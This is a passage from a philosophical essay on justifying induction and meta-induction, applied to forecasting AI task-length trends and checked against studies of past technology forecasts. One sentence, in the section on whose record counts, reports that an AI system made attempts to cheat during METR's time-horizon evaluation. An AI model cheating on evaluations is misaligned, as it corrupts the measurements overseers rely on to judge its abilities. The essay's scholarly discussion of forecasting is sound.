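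Reichenbach's argument cannot rule out the sceptic's policy if we apply it only to her predictions as a whole. Suppose she and the forecaster each make 10,000 predictions, of which ten concern AI, and they agree about the other 9,990. Even if the forecaster gets all ten right and the sceptic gets all ten wrong, their overall success rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points. If they keep making predictions and the share about AI shrinks towards zero, the difference between their success rates does too. So the success of induction in general does not show that it is the best policy for predictions about AI.

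Pitts makes a related point against the claim that anyone who wants to predict the future must accept induction. A policy of following induction with a few well-chosen exceptions agrees with induction often enough to support science and daily life. An argument that people need induction for those purposes therefore can't rule out the exceptions.

The forecaster can make a strong reply by applying Reichenbach's argument to AI alone. The argument has no premise about subject matter, so the cases need not be physical, familiar or slow to change. It assumes only that a series either has a limit or does not. Suppose the sceptic predicts the frequency of some event in AI. If she always subtracts 0.1 from the observed frequency, she will miss the limit, if there is one. If her correction shrinks towards zero, she will find the limit, but then she is using one of the rules that share the straight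 rule's guarantee. If she makes no prediction, she cannot find it. A permanent exception for AI therefore does no better than induction at finding limits, and it may do worse.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because it needs a long series of AI cases. Clendinnen's clairvoyant departed from science only two or three times. If he keeps making predictions, his record will eventually show whether he is genuine or a fraud, but Pitts notes that he may retire or die before anyone can tell. An AI sceptic may likewise make only two or three predictions that matter, such as whether systems will complete 16-hour tasks by a certain date. The guarantee does not apply to so short a series.

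Clendinnen had a different reason for thinking that an exception without evidence is irrational. In *Rational Expectation and Simplicity* (1982), he argued that an inductive prediction may succeed, while any other kind depends on an arbitrary decision and so is no better than a guess. He applied the same test to rules of prediction, arguing that anyone who adopts a rule more complex than the known facts require has made an arbitrary choice.

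Adding "except here" to a rule makes it more complex. Suppose a forecaster has records for twenty technologies, AI among them. For each one, she could predict that its trend will continue or that it will end today. This gives 2²⁰ possible rules, more than a million, and all of them fit the records equally well. If no evidence singles out AI, exempting it is as arbitrary as exempting batteries, or batteries and vaccines together.

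Clendinnen's test also bears on the choice between curves. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and the faster-than-exponential one needs a rate at which the doubling time shortens. The four readings fit a plain exponential, so either addition would be a guess. But which continuation is simplest may depend on the scale, since progress that is exponential in hours can be a straight line on an index of test scores.

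Why arbitrariness matters also needs explaining, since a guess can be right and Clendinnen did not claim that inductive predictions are likely to be true. The first of his earlier attempts at a vindication argued that only induction is objective, meaning that everyone who uses it will reach the same conclusions. According to *Reply to A Response* (1970), Clendinnen accepted that this version had failed, and its critic thought the new one he had sketched failed too.

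Still, his test is a useful challenge to the sceptic. She can answer it by giving a reason to treat AI differently, and there may be a good one. But that reason will be evidence about what makes trends fail, so her treatment of AI will no longer be an exception to induction. If she has no such evidence, the vindication does not prove her wrong about any particular forecast, but she has no more reason to exempt AI than anything else on the list.

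### The evidence for novelty

A person in the primitive state of knowledge, with only one series, could not call a domain radically new. To say that AI differs from earlier technologies, she has to know something about those technologies and know that the differences matter. Anyone who can defend the claim of novelty is therefore in the advanced state and already accepts many inductions.

Every case is new in some respect. Carbon looks nothing like copper, but chemists still expected it to melt. The sceptic may correctly point out that AI systems can help build better AI systems, whereas a vaccine can't help develop the next vaccine. But this difference affects a growth forecast only if such feedback makes growth faster or less regular. She has to learn whether it does, and in which direction to adjust the forecast, from AI's own record or from other processes that feed on themselves.

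A person in the advanced state may need very few observations from the new domain. Reichenbach's example was the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Chemists in his day had one theory that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston and another that it takes something in from the air. Lavoisier showed that a body was heavier after burning than before, which favoured the second theory. A single experiment could settle the matter because earlier inductions had ruled out other explanations and made it probable that all combustion works the same way. Someone who counts only the observations inside a domain can therefore badly underestimate how much evidence there is about it.

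Earlier inductions also help to show which part of a case is new. Reichenbach described biologists who changed the food of tadpoles and found that the length of their intestines changed. The experiment was convincing because everything except the food was already familiar. The biologists knew, for example, that the tadpoles' other living conditions had no such effect. We can divide an AI forecast in the same way. There are many past cases to consult on how fast companies can build power stations and factories, but we are less familiar with what a given increase in computing power will add to an AI system's abilities. A sceptic who says that AI is new should say which part she means, because novelty in AI abilities is no reason to ignore what people know about building power stations and factories.

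Background evidence can therefore raise the weight of a trend forecast or lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among technologies that had doubled three times in a row, one in five went on to double four more times. If these precedents apply to AI, the forecast of 16 hours has a weight of 0.2. Now suppose that for technologies as unusual as AI, precedents of this kind have been a good guide in seven cases out of ten. If *x* is the unknown chance of four more doublings when precedents are no guide, the weight of the forecast is

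0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3*x*

Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, the weight lies between 0.14 and 0.44. If precedents were no guide at all, it could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

The possibility that AI is new therefore makes the weight less certain, but it doesn't show that the forecast is too high. Most of the range is above 0.2, the figure that the precedents alone would give. A sceptic who wants a lower figure needs evidence that trends in unprecedented domains tend to stop early, and an enthusiast who wants a higher one needs evidence that they tend to last. A forecaster who wants to keep 0.2 needs evidence that the precedents resemble AI in the ways that matter, just as someone who denies the resemblance needs evidence that they don't.

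## Comparing methods of prediction instead of events

Someone who asks how often precedents have been a good guide has moved from studying a technology to studying a method of prediction. Reichenbach made the same move when he tried to answer the objection that defeats his original argument.

### The clairvoyant objection

The objection is that a clairvoyant could foresee who will die of eating a death cap even if the deaths have no limiting frequency. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg traces this objection to a 1936 paper by Herz.

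Reichenbach claimed that induction succeeds if any method does, whatever the world is like. A single conceivable world in which clairvoyance succeeds and induction fails is enough to refute this claim, even if no real clairvoyants exist. The other method could also be an ordinary one, since some series without a limiting frequency follow an easily predicted pattern.

Reichenbach replied that people would have to check the clairvoyant. In a passage that Pitts quotes, he proposed that "we demand the forecast of the clairvoyant and compare it with later observations". If the two agree well, we infer by induction that her next predictions will come true. If she is an impostor, we will find out from her record. So anyone who has good reason to trust her got that reason by induction.

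The philosopher Brian Skyrms distinguished two levels that this reply treats as one. People apply a method to events on the first level and to methods of prediction on the second. The clairvoyant's figures in this table are invented.

| Level | Cases in the record | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | People who ate a death cap | 800 of 1,000 died | About 80 percent will die |
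| Methods | The clairvoyant's predictions | 990 of 1,000 came true | About 99 percent will come true |

Reichenbach's reply vindicates induction about methods, which means judging methods by their past success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the reply leaves open whether some other method does better than object-induction, the prediction of events from past events. Someone who carefully checks the clairvoyant's record may conclude that she should listen to the clairvoyant instead of predicting from past mushroom deaths.

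### The prediction game

Reichenbach never worked out how a person could use the clairvoyant's record to predict as well as the clairvoyant does. Gerhard Schurz did so in a series of papers and in his book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), using results from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. His method, meta-induction, predicts events by weighting other methods according to their past success. He compared it only with methods whose predictions the forecaster can see before she makes her own, which excludes a clairvoyant who keeps her predictions private.

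Schurz described the contest as a game played in rounds. In the version that Briesen presents, it has these parts:

- Each round ends with an event eₙ, which is a number from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.
- Before the event, every method M in a finite pool announces a prediction pₙ(M), also from 0 to 1.
- The method's loss is the distance between the two, |pₙ(M) − eₙ|, and its score is 1 minus the loss.
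- Its success rate, sucₙ(M), is its average score over the first *n* rounds.

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. The meta-inductivist sees everyone's prediction and past success rate before making her own prediction. Her method is optimal for a pool of methods if, whatever happens, its long-run success rate is at least as high as that of every method in the pool.

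### Why copying the last winner fails

She might copy whichever method did best in the last round. Briesen shows that this can fail when two methods always disagree and take turns being right. Suppose forecaster A is right about rain on odd days and forecaster B on even days. On day 2 the copier follows A, who was right on day 1 but is now wrong. On day 3 she follows B, who was right on day 2 but is now wrong. A and B are each right half the time, but the copier is never right after the first day.

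Schurz argued that every strategy that follows one favourite at a time can fail in some world, however cleverly it chooses the favourite. Suppose two forecasters always disagree and one of them is right every day. However the copier chooses between them each day, her choice may always turn out to be wrong, which gives her a success rate of zero. But the two forecasters' success rates add up to 1, so the better of them is right at least half the time.

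### The weighted average

Schurz's solution is to mix the predictions. A method's attractivity is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own:

aₙ(M) = sucₙ(M) − sucₙ(MI)

The weight wₙ(M) equals the attractivity if that is positive and zero if it is not, so she ignores any method that has done worse than she has. Her next prediction is the weighted average

pₙ₊₁(MI) = Σ wₙ(M) pₙ₊₁(M) / Σ wₙ(M)

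where both sums run over all the methods in the pool. If no method is ahead of her, she can predict whatever she likes.

As an invented example, suppose forecasters have used four methods in each of ten half-years to predict whether the length of task that AI systems can complete will double in the next half-year. The first method extrapolates the trend, the second relies on expert opinion, the third uses a causal model of what drives progress, such as spending on computing power, and the fourth always predicts no change. The meta-inductivist's success rate so far is 0.70.

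| Method | Success rate | Attractivity | Weight | Chance it gives the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Causal model | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Expert judgement | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "No change" | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 |

Her forecast is (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.15, or 0.80.

The same formula solves her problem with the two rain forecasters. In the next table, the copier starts with B and the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5 on the first day.

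| Days | A and B | Copier | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0% | 48% |

Her success rate approaches 50 percent, although anyone who noticed the alternation could be right every day. The guarantee covers only the methods in the pool. If someone adds the method "believe whoever was wrong yesterday", her success rate will climb towards 100 percent.

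### The theorem and its proof

In the long run, any shortfall between the meta-inductivist's success rate and the best in the pool shrinks to zero. This holds for every sequence of events and every finite pool. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, also cites a bound from Schurz's book that applies after any number of rounds. With *m* methods in the pool,

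sucₙ(MI) ≥ sucₙ(best method) − √(m/n)

The proof uses each method's lead, the number of points by which its total score exceeds the meta-inductivist's. A lead is *n* times the method's attractivity, so using positive leads as weights gives the same prediction as using positive attractivities.

1. With this loss function, the loss of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the losses. So if we multiply each method's gain on her in a round by its weight and add up the results, the total is zero or less.
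2. Now square every positive lead and add the squares. If a positive lead L changes by *g*, its square changes by at most 2L*g* + *g*². By step 1, the 2L*g* terms add up to zero or less. A method that was not ahead adds at most *g*². Scores in one round never differ by more than 1, so the sum of squares grows by at most *m* per round.
3. After *n* rounds the sum is at most *mn*, so no lead is greater than √(*mn*).
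4. Dividing by *n* gives the bound on the difference between success rates, √(*m*/*n*).

These steps don't require the events to have limiting frequencies. The events may be random or lawless, or may even depend on the forecasts, as when a prediction of rapid progress attracts the investment that brings it about. The theorem therefore holds even if AI is radically new in any of the four senses. The clairvoyant is no longer an objection either, because the meta-inductivist will eventually do about as well as she does if her predictions are available.

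For five methods, the bound gives the following figures. The last column assumes that the best of them has a success rate of 0.80.

| Rounds | Largest possible shortfall | Success rate guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Other weightings do better when the pool of methods is large. Sterkenburg reports bounds whose main term, for *m* methods after *n* rounds, is √(ln *m*/*n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For five methods, this term is 0.40 after 10 rounds, 0.13 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000, before any constant factor.

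Briesen says the finite-time guarantee solves two of Reichenbach's problems, the dependence on the long run and the many rules that share the same limit. His claim that only one variant of meta-induction is optimal in the short run seems too strong. With five methods, √(5/*n*) is at least 1 for the first five rounds, so any forecasts satisfy the bound in those rounds. Other weightings also have guarantees, including one in which the weights grow exponentially with the leads. If each extra point multiplies a weight by about 2.7, a reasonable setting after ten rounds, the forecast in the four-method example is 0.75 instead of 0.80.

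The guarantee also depends on how people score forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a doubling is 0.7. Under the loss function above, her expected loss is 0.42 if she says 0.7 but only 0.30 if she says 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Squaring the distance corrects this, because her expected loss becomes 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.30 if she says 1. The theorem holds for squared loss too.

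The result does not hold if the meta-inductivist may only answer yes or no. She then cannot hedge, and she may be wrong every time, as the copier was. To address this, Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductivists whose average answer approximates the weighted answer. Sterkenburg finds it less artificial to let a single forecaster state a probability.

### From combining methods to trusting induction

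Schurz had now justified a way of combining methods, but Hume had asked about predicting events, such as whether bread will nourish us. If clairvoyants had the best record, a meta-inductivist would follow them. Schurz therefore added the observation that in many fields some inductive method has been much more successful than every non-inductive one, while the reverse has not happened in any field. Meta-induction therefore favours object-induction (induction about events) in our world. This argument appeals to past success without being circular, because the justification for favouring successful methods is mathematical. Bakshi remarks that Schurz spent less than two pages of a 372-page book on this second step.

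Sterkenburg objects that the argument justifies less than Schurz wanted. The theorem supports following the weighted average, which agrees with object-induction only while object-induction has nearly all the weight. In the example, trend extrapolation has two thirds of the weight and gives 0.90, but the theorem supports 0.80. The weights may also change after the next round, so the argument can at best justify following induction for now, not as a lasting method. Schurz answered in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* with a version of meta-induction meant to support general laws as well as the next prediction.

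A justification that holds only for now may be enough for someone who needs only the next forecast. But the forecast of 16-hour tasks in two years depends on four more doublings, and anyone who makes it must keep to one method for four rounds without seeing how the weights change.

Bakshi also asks how to tell which methods count as object-induction. This is a practical problem for AI forecasts, because the forecasts of 3, 5.8, 16 and 90 hours all project some feature of the same four readings. A good record for induction in general is no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over the others. Schurz and Thorn suggested taking the answer from Norton, who holds that facts about each domain determine which inductions are good there.

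Bakshi replies that the two theories can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. On Norton's account this was a good inference from the start, because known facts about crystals supported it. But it had no record of success that would have led a meta-inductivist to prefer it. Someone with a well-supported causal model of a new technology is in the same position. However good the reasons for the model are, a meta-inductivist has no grounds to prefer it until its predictions start coming true.

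Even a long record cannot distinguish between methods that have always made the same predictions. Suppose one forecaster says that the doubling will continue, and another says that it will continue until the end of next year and then stop. Their records are identical today, so they have the same weight, and their records will not differ until after next year. Bakshi calls this the indetermination problem.

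In an unfinished draft, *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, Huegerich (2025) suggests a way to rule out such twins. If a step in a method has never affected any of its predictions, he does not count that step as part of what succeeded. The clause about next year has not affected any prediction yet, so only plain doubling counts as having succeeded. This rules out the twin but not the S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 8 hours, because that ceiling has already slightly affected the curve's values.

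### The straight rule applied to methods

Briesen thinks that a simpler repair is closer to what Reichenbach had in mind. He applies the straight rule to track records and calls this method-induction. It does not predict events, but only how often a method will be right. He calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. Reichenbach's argument then becomes:

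1. Either some method of predicting events is reliable or none is.
2. If one is, the straight rule will eventually identify it from its record.
3. If none is, nobody can find one.
4. So method-induction does at least as well as any other way of looking for reliable methods, in the long run.

The clairvoyant is no longer a counterexample to premise 3. If she is reliable, then by definition her correct predictions have a limiting frequency, and the straight rule will converge to it. Briesen then takes a second step like Schurz's. He applies the rule to methods people actually use and concludes that scientific methods have proved more reliable than their rivals.

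This version has several advantages. It doesn't require turning predictions into numbers between 0 and 1, so people can also use it to judge methods that propose general laws, by counting how many of those laws turn out to be false. It supports the method itself, not just its next prediction. Briesen also hopes that an argument this simple will persuade people who distrust science, which a theorem from machine learning is unlikely to do.

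The main loss is the finite-time guarantee. Method-induction is guaranteed to work only in the long run, and Briesen acknowledges that other rules share this long-run guarantee. Suppose a believer in clairvoyance adds 5/*n* to every clairvoyant's success rate after *n* predictions. A clairvoyant who has been right in four cases out of ten then gets 0.90 and passes as reliable. The correction shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the believer will also find the true frequency in the end.

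A definition based on limits also excludes some useful methods. Briesen considers one whose success rate swings between 0.81 and 0.99 forever. The rate never falls below the threshold, but it has no limit, so the method is not reliable by his definition. He says we can either accept this or use a looser notion of a limit that allows such swings. He also admits that five methods might be equally reliable and still disagree about the next event. A user of method-induction then needs a further rule to choose among them, whereas Schurz's weighted average gives her a forecast.

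### Pools that grow

Schurz's theorem assumes a finite pool of methods, and in 2010 the philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected that the number of possible methods is unlimited. Schurz replied that people have finite minds and can consider only finitely many methods. His reply reasonably describes forecasters, but it makes the guarantee depend on which methods they have thought of.

They cannot avoid the problem by including everything a computer could calculate. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction*, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any forecasting program, we can construct a series of yes-or-no events by running the program before each event and choosing an outcome to which it gave a chance of one half or less. The program never learns this series, but some other program predicts it perfectly, because the series is computable. So no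 program can match every other program. A weighted average of all of them could, but no computer can calculate that average.

A finite pool of methods can also keep growing as people invent new ones. Sterkenburg argued in 2019 that Schurz's argument needs a kind of optimality that covers this case. If one method joins in every round, the number of methods *m* equals the number of rounds *n*, and √(*m*/*n*) stays at 1, so the bound never rules anything out. The logarithmic term √(ln *m*/*n*) would still shrink, to 0.08 after 1,000 rounds, but that calculation treats every method as if it had been predicting since the first round.

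People can sometimes reconstruct the track record a new method would have had. Huegerich recommends hiding some of the known data and using the method to predict it. If the AI forecaster hides her last reading, she is left with 7.5, 15 and 30 minutes. Projecting the doubling time gives the correct answer, 60, while projecting the latest gain gives 45. The S-shaped curve gives about 58, which is too close to 60 to rule the curve out.

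Such tests are convincing only if the method's designer did not use the answers. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten yes-or-no answers, so if someone proposes a method for each, exactly one will by luck have a perfect record over any ten past events. Machine learning researchers call it leakage when information about the answers gets into a method meant to predict them.

### Whose record counts

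A meta-inductivist needs to know what happened in the past. In Schurz's game she remembers every round, but real people depend on what others tell them. Pitts argues that this dependence matters most where people disagree about induction. Schurz wrote in 2008 that we know by experience that non-inductive methods have failed. Many believers in prophecy or divination would deny this, and they often cite a record of past successes. The ancient Stoics defended divination this way. In the Book of Numbers, God rebukes the Israelites for fearing the walled cities of Canaan after all the signs they had seen in Egypt. On Pitts's reading, God complains that they are judging by military experience when his own record is better.

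If an inductivist rejects the reported miracles on the grounds that such things never happen, she is using induction to decide what goes into the record by which she means to justify induction. The philosopher Arthur Burks noted in 1953 that people with different inductive methods will reconstruct different pasts, and that each may then find that his own method did well. Schurz later proposed criteria for accepting testimony. Pitts thinks that these criteria are crucial to the argument and that people might question them.

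Technology forecasters can avoid some of these disputes by recording dated predictions and agreeing in advance how to score them, but they may still disagree about the outcome. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the system's attempts to cheat. A meta-inductivist has to decide which figure to accept before she can score any method.

### A new technology and a pool of four

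The four methods in the example would have to compete for a long time before the guarantee became useful. With *m* = 4, the bound √(4/*n*) is 1 after four rounds, which excludes nothing. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes 1,600 rounds, or 800 years at two rounds a year. Forecasts two years ahead add a further delay, since nobody can score the first of them until two years have passed. A government that must decide before then will have no scores for such forecasts except those it can reconstruct from older data.

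The bound describes the worst case, and meta-induction often does better. For the two rain forecasters, the shortfall was a little over a third of the bound. But a forecaster who expects meta-induction to beat the worst case for a new technology is making an induction that the theorem does not support.

The guarantee is stronger when the methods state probabilities and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg proves that the total score of a suitable weighted average then never falls short of the best method's by more than a fixed amount. If four methods start with equal weights, the probability that the average gives to the whole series of events is at least a quarter of what the best method gave it. Spread over four rounds, this is a factor of at least about 0.71 per round, and over twenty rounds at least 0.93. The average can therefore stay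 reasonably close to the best of the four within ten years of half-yearly forecasts. But matching the best method helps little if all four are bad. Logarithmic scoring is also harsh, because a method that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

To get more rounds, forecasters could start with thousands of past predictions about other technologies, such as computer chips, batteries and solar panels, and add those about AI at the end. The theorem allows this because the events in a game need not resemble one another, but it guarantees only the overall success rate. Over 1,600 rounds with four methods, the meta-inductivist's total score may fall up to √(4 × 1,600), or 80 points, behind that of the best method. If only six of those rounds concern AI, she could score nothing in all six and still satisfy the bound. Averaging hid the intermittent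 sceptic's exception for AI in the same way.

She could instead give AI forecasts more weight than the others, but then everything depends on how much more. Suppose that in 200 forecasts about other technologies, trend extrapolation had a success rate of 0.80 and expert judgement 0.70, and that in six forecasts about AI the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. These numbers are invented, and how such forecasts have really fared is a separate matter. If each outside forecast counts as a fraction *w* of an AI forecast, trend extrapolation leads by 200 × 0.10 × *w* points outside AI and trails by 6 × 0.15 points within it. The two are equal when

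20*w* = 0.9, so *w* = 0.045

Trend extrapolation has a better record than expert judgement if a forecast about batteries is given more than 4.5 percent of the weight of one about AI, and a worse record if the weight is lower.

Meta-induction does not supply *w*. Huegerich faces the same question in his framework, where a method's record is its success at similar predictions, weighted by similarity. When people disagree about which predictions are similar, he suggests widening the class to everything the forecaster will ever have to predict, weighted by importance. His draft leaves open how to justify extending a record from past cases to future ones.

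The forecaster might try to estimate *w* from history. If methods that did well on chips usually went on to do well on batteries, records carry over between those two technologies. She could also treat "use all records" and "use only AI records" as two more methods and compare their results. But AI would provide as few results for comparing these two as for comparing the original methods, and to count their results on other technologies, she would have to assume that AI resembles those technologies in this respect. Someone who says that AI has no precedent rejects that assumption, so she cannot support her own preferred method with its record on other technologies either.

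## How trend forecasts of new technologies have fared

The last example used invented success rates, but researchers have measured real ones. Most of them use hindcasting, in which they apply a forecasting rule to the data available in some past year and compare the forecast with what happened. This lets them test a rule thousands of times without waiting decades, but they already know how each data series turned out, which can affect the series they choose to test.

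### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules for predicting costs. Their data covered the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. At each starting date, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

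One of the rules was Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form that Nagy and colleagues tested, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. The AI forecaster also assumes a constant yearly percentage change, but in task lengths rather than costs. Another rule was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

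In Nagy and colleagues' comparison, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit noise in the old data. The S-shaped and faster-than-exponential curves for AI carry the same risk.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 2.5 percent a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five, giving a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

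Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Slow-changing products such as beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A rule's average record is therefore at best a rough guide to how well it will forecast a particular series.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls with each doubling also falls at a regular rate over time, so the two laws make nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a later comparison with the same outcome. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction.

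The two laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose that output has doubled every year while cost has fallen by 20 percent a year, and that output then stays flat. After four years, Moore's law predicts a cost of 41 percent of its present level, while Wright's law predicts 70 percent because the total ever made has only tripled. Forecasts of AI progress based on the calendar would differ in the same way from those based on spending on computing power if that spending levelled off. The hindcasts offer little help in choosing between the two laws, since few technologies in the data had a large fall in production.

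### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law that starts from the latest known cost. They averaged the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years and projected that average forward. As with the AI forecaster's average growth rate, only the first and last readings affect the result. Their study therefore directly tests the straight rule applied to growth rates. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

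They assumed that each year's change consists of a fixed rate plus a random surprise of typical size *K*, and that the surprises accumulate. If the forecaster has *m* past changes and looks τ years ahead, her expected squared error is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future surprises. The second comes from error in her estimate of the fixed rate, which is based on only *m* changes. That error recurs in every year of the forecast. This table gives the typical error as a multiple of *K*.

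| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The actual errors grew with the horizon in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Surprises tended to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, their model matched the observed errors well. However, they set the strength of the effect from those same errors, so this part of the match was not a forecast.

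For horizons of up to 11 years, they found that the forecasts had no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Over longer horizons, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 past changes to 16, which suggests that the old data were still informative. If rates of progress had changed often, shorter windows should have produced smaller errors. This is some evidence for starting METR's trend line in 2019 instead of 2024, but it is not strong evidence, because a forecaster who prefers the later date believes that AI has had a kind of break that most of these technologies did not have.

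Farmer and Lafond used their results to estimate probabilities for a forecast of solar module prices. The price had fallen by about 10 percent a year for 33 years, to 82 cents per watt in 2013. At that rate, it would fall to about 15 cents in 2030, a drop of 1.7 in the logarithm of the price. The typical error on the same scale is about 1.03. For the price to be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, the forecast would have to miss by at least about 1.65 times the typical error, which has a probability of about 5 percent.

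In Reichenbach's terms, this turns a blind posit into an appraised one. The forecast came from the solar record, and the record of the other technologies showed that error estimates of this kind are reliable. The appraisal depends on assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, with different rates and amounts of noise. Farmer and Lafond called this assumption bold but thought the results supported it.

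The AI forecaster can't judge her own forecast this way, because her four readings give only three changes, and the expected squared error is infinite if she also estimates *K* from them. She would need to get *K* from another source. Suppose she knew that growth in a half-year typically differs from the average by 0.3 doublings. Her two-year forecast would then have a typical error of 0.3 × √(4 + 16/3), or 0.92 doublings, so her forecast of 16 hours would become a range of about 8.5 to 30 hours.

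Even 0.3 may be too small, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less regularly. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 percent a year, with typical surprises of about 2 percent. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its cost fell by more than half each year, but a typical surprise could more than double the cost or cut it by more than half. A task length that doubles every six months is growing faster than any technology in their sample improved.

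### Experts against trend lines

Governments and firms usually ask experts to forecast what a technology will cost. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. They ran the models on the data available when the experts made their forecasts, then checked both sets of forecasts against the costs observed in 2019.

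The models did better overall. Their middle estimates were closer to the true costs than the experts' for five of the six technologies. Each forecast also came with a range meant to contain the true cost nine times in ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The experts were overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews of expert forecasts also often found serious overconfidence.

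The comparison covers only six technologies, and they are related, so whatever made one cheaper than expected may have affected the others. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by one of the research centres involved, no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general.

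Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six. Meng and colleagues thought that widespread policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured. Forecasts for electric truck batteries were even more pessimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

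However, experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Assuming that progress will always be faster than experts say therefore wouldn't correct their forecasts.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues studied predictions that an event would happen by a certain time. They coded each forecast for nine attributes, including method, time horizon and type of technology. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

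The events that experts predicted did happen more often than those predicted by any other method, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Fye and colleagues therefore concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. But experts may have chosen safer events to predict, such as that projects already under way would succeed, which would raise their score without showing better judgement.

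Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, described a larger set of forecasts in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes the report. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Six of eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the attributes the analysts had recorded were not enough to build a model that could predict which forecasts would come true.

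In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reports that fewer than half came true by then. In computing and communications, where people could already see sustained trends, about 80 percent did. Open Philanthropy (2017) is inclined to think that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent of the whole list to come true. If so, they were badly overconfident.

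People who used trends to forecast costs and dated events have generally done better than people who relied on opinion. The direct comparison of costs covers ten years at most, and the evidence beyond that is poor. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because so many were too vague to score.

None of this helps with a technology that has hardly any record to extrapolate. One remedy is to ask experts about something they can judge better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customizing, then assigned it the rates of progress of technologies with similar ratings. In tests on onshore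 wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual ones by 83 to 100 percent. The method applies Reichenbach's advice about reference classes, and it works only if the new technology resembles older ones in the ways the experts rate.

### Trends that bent

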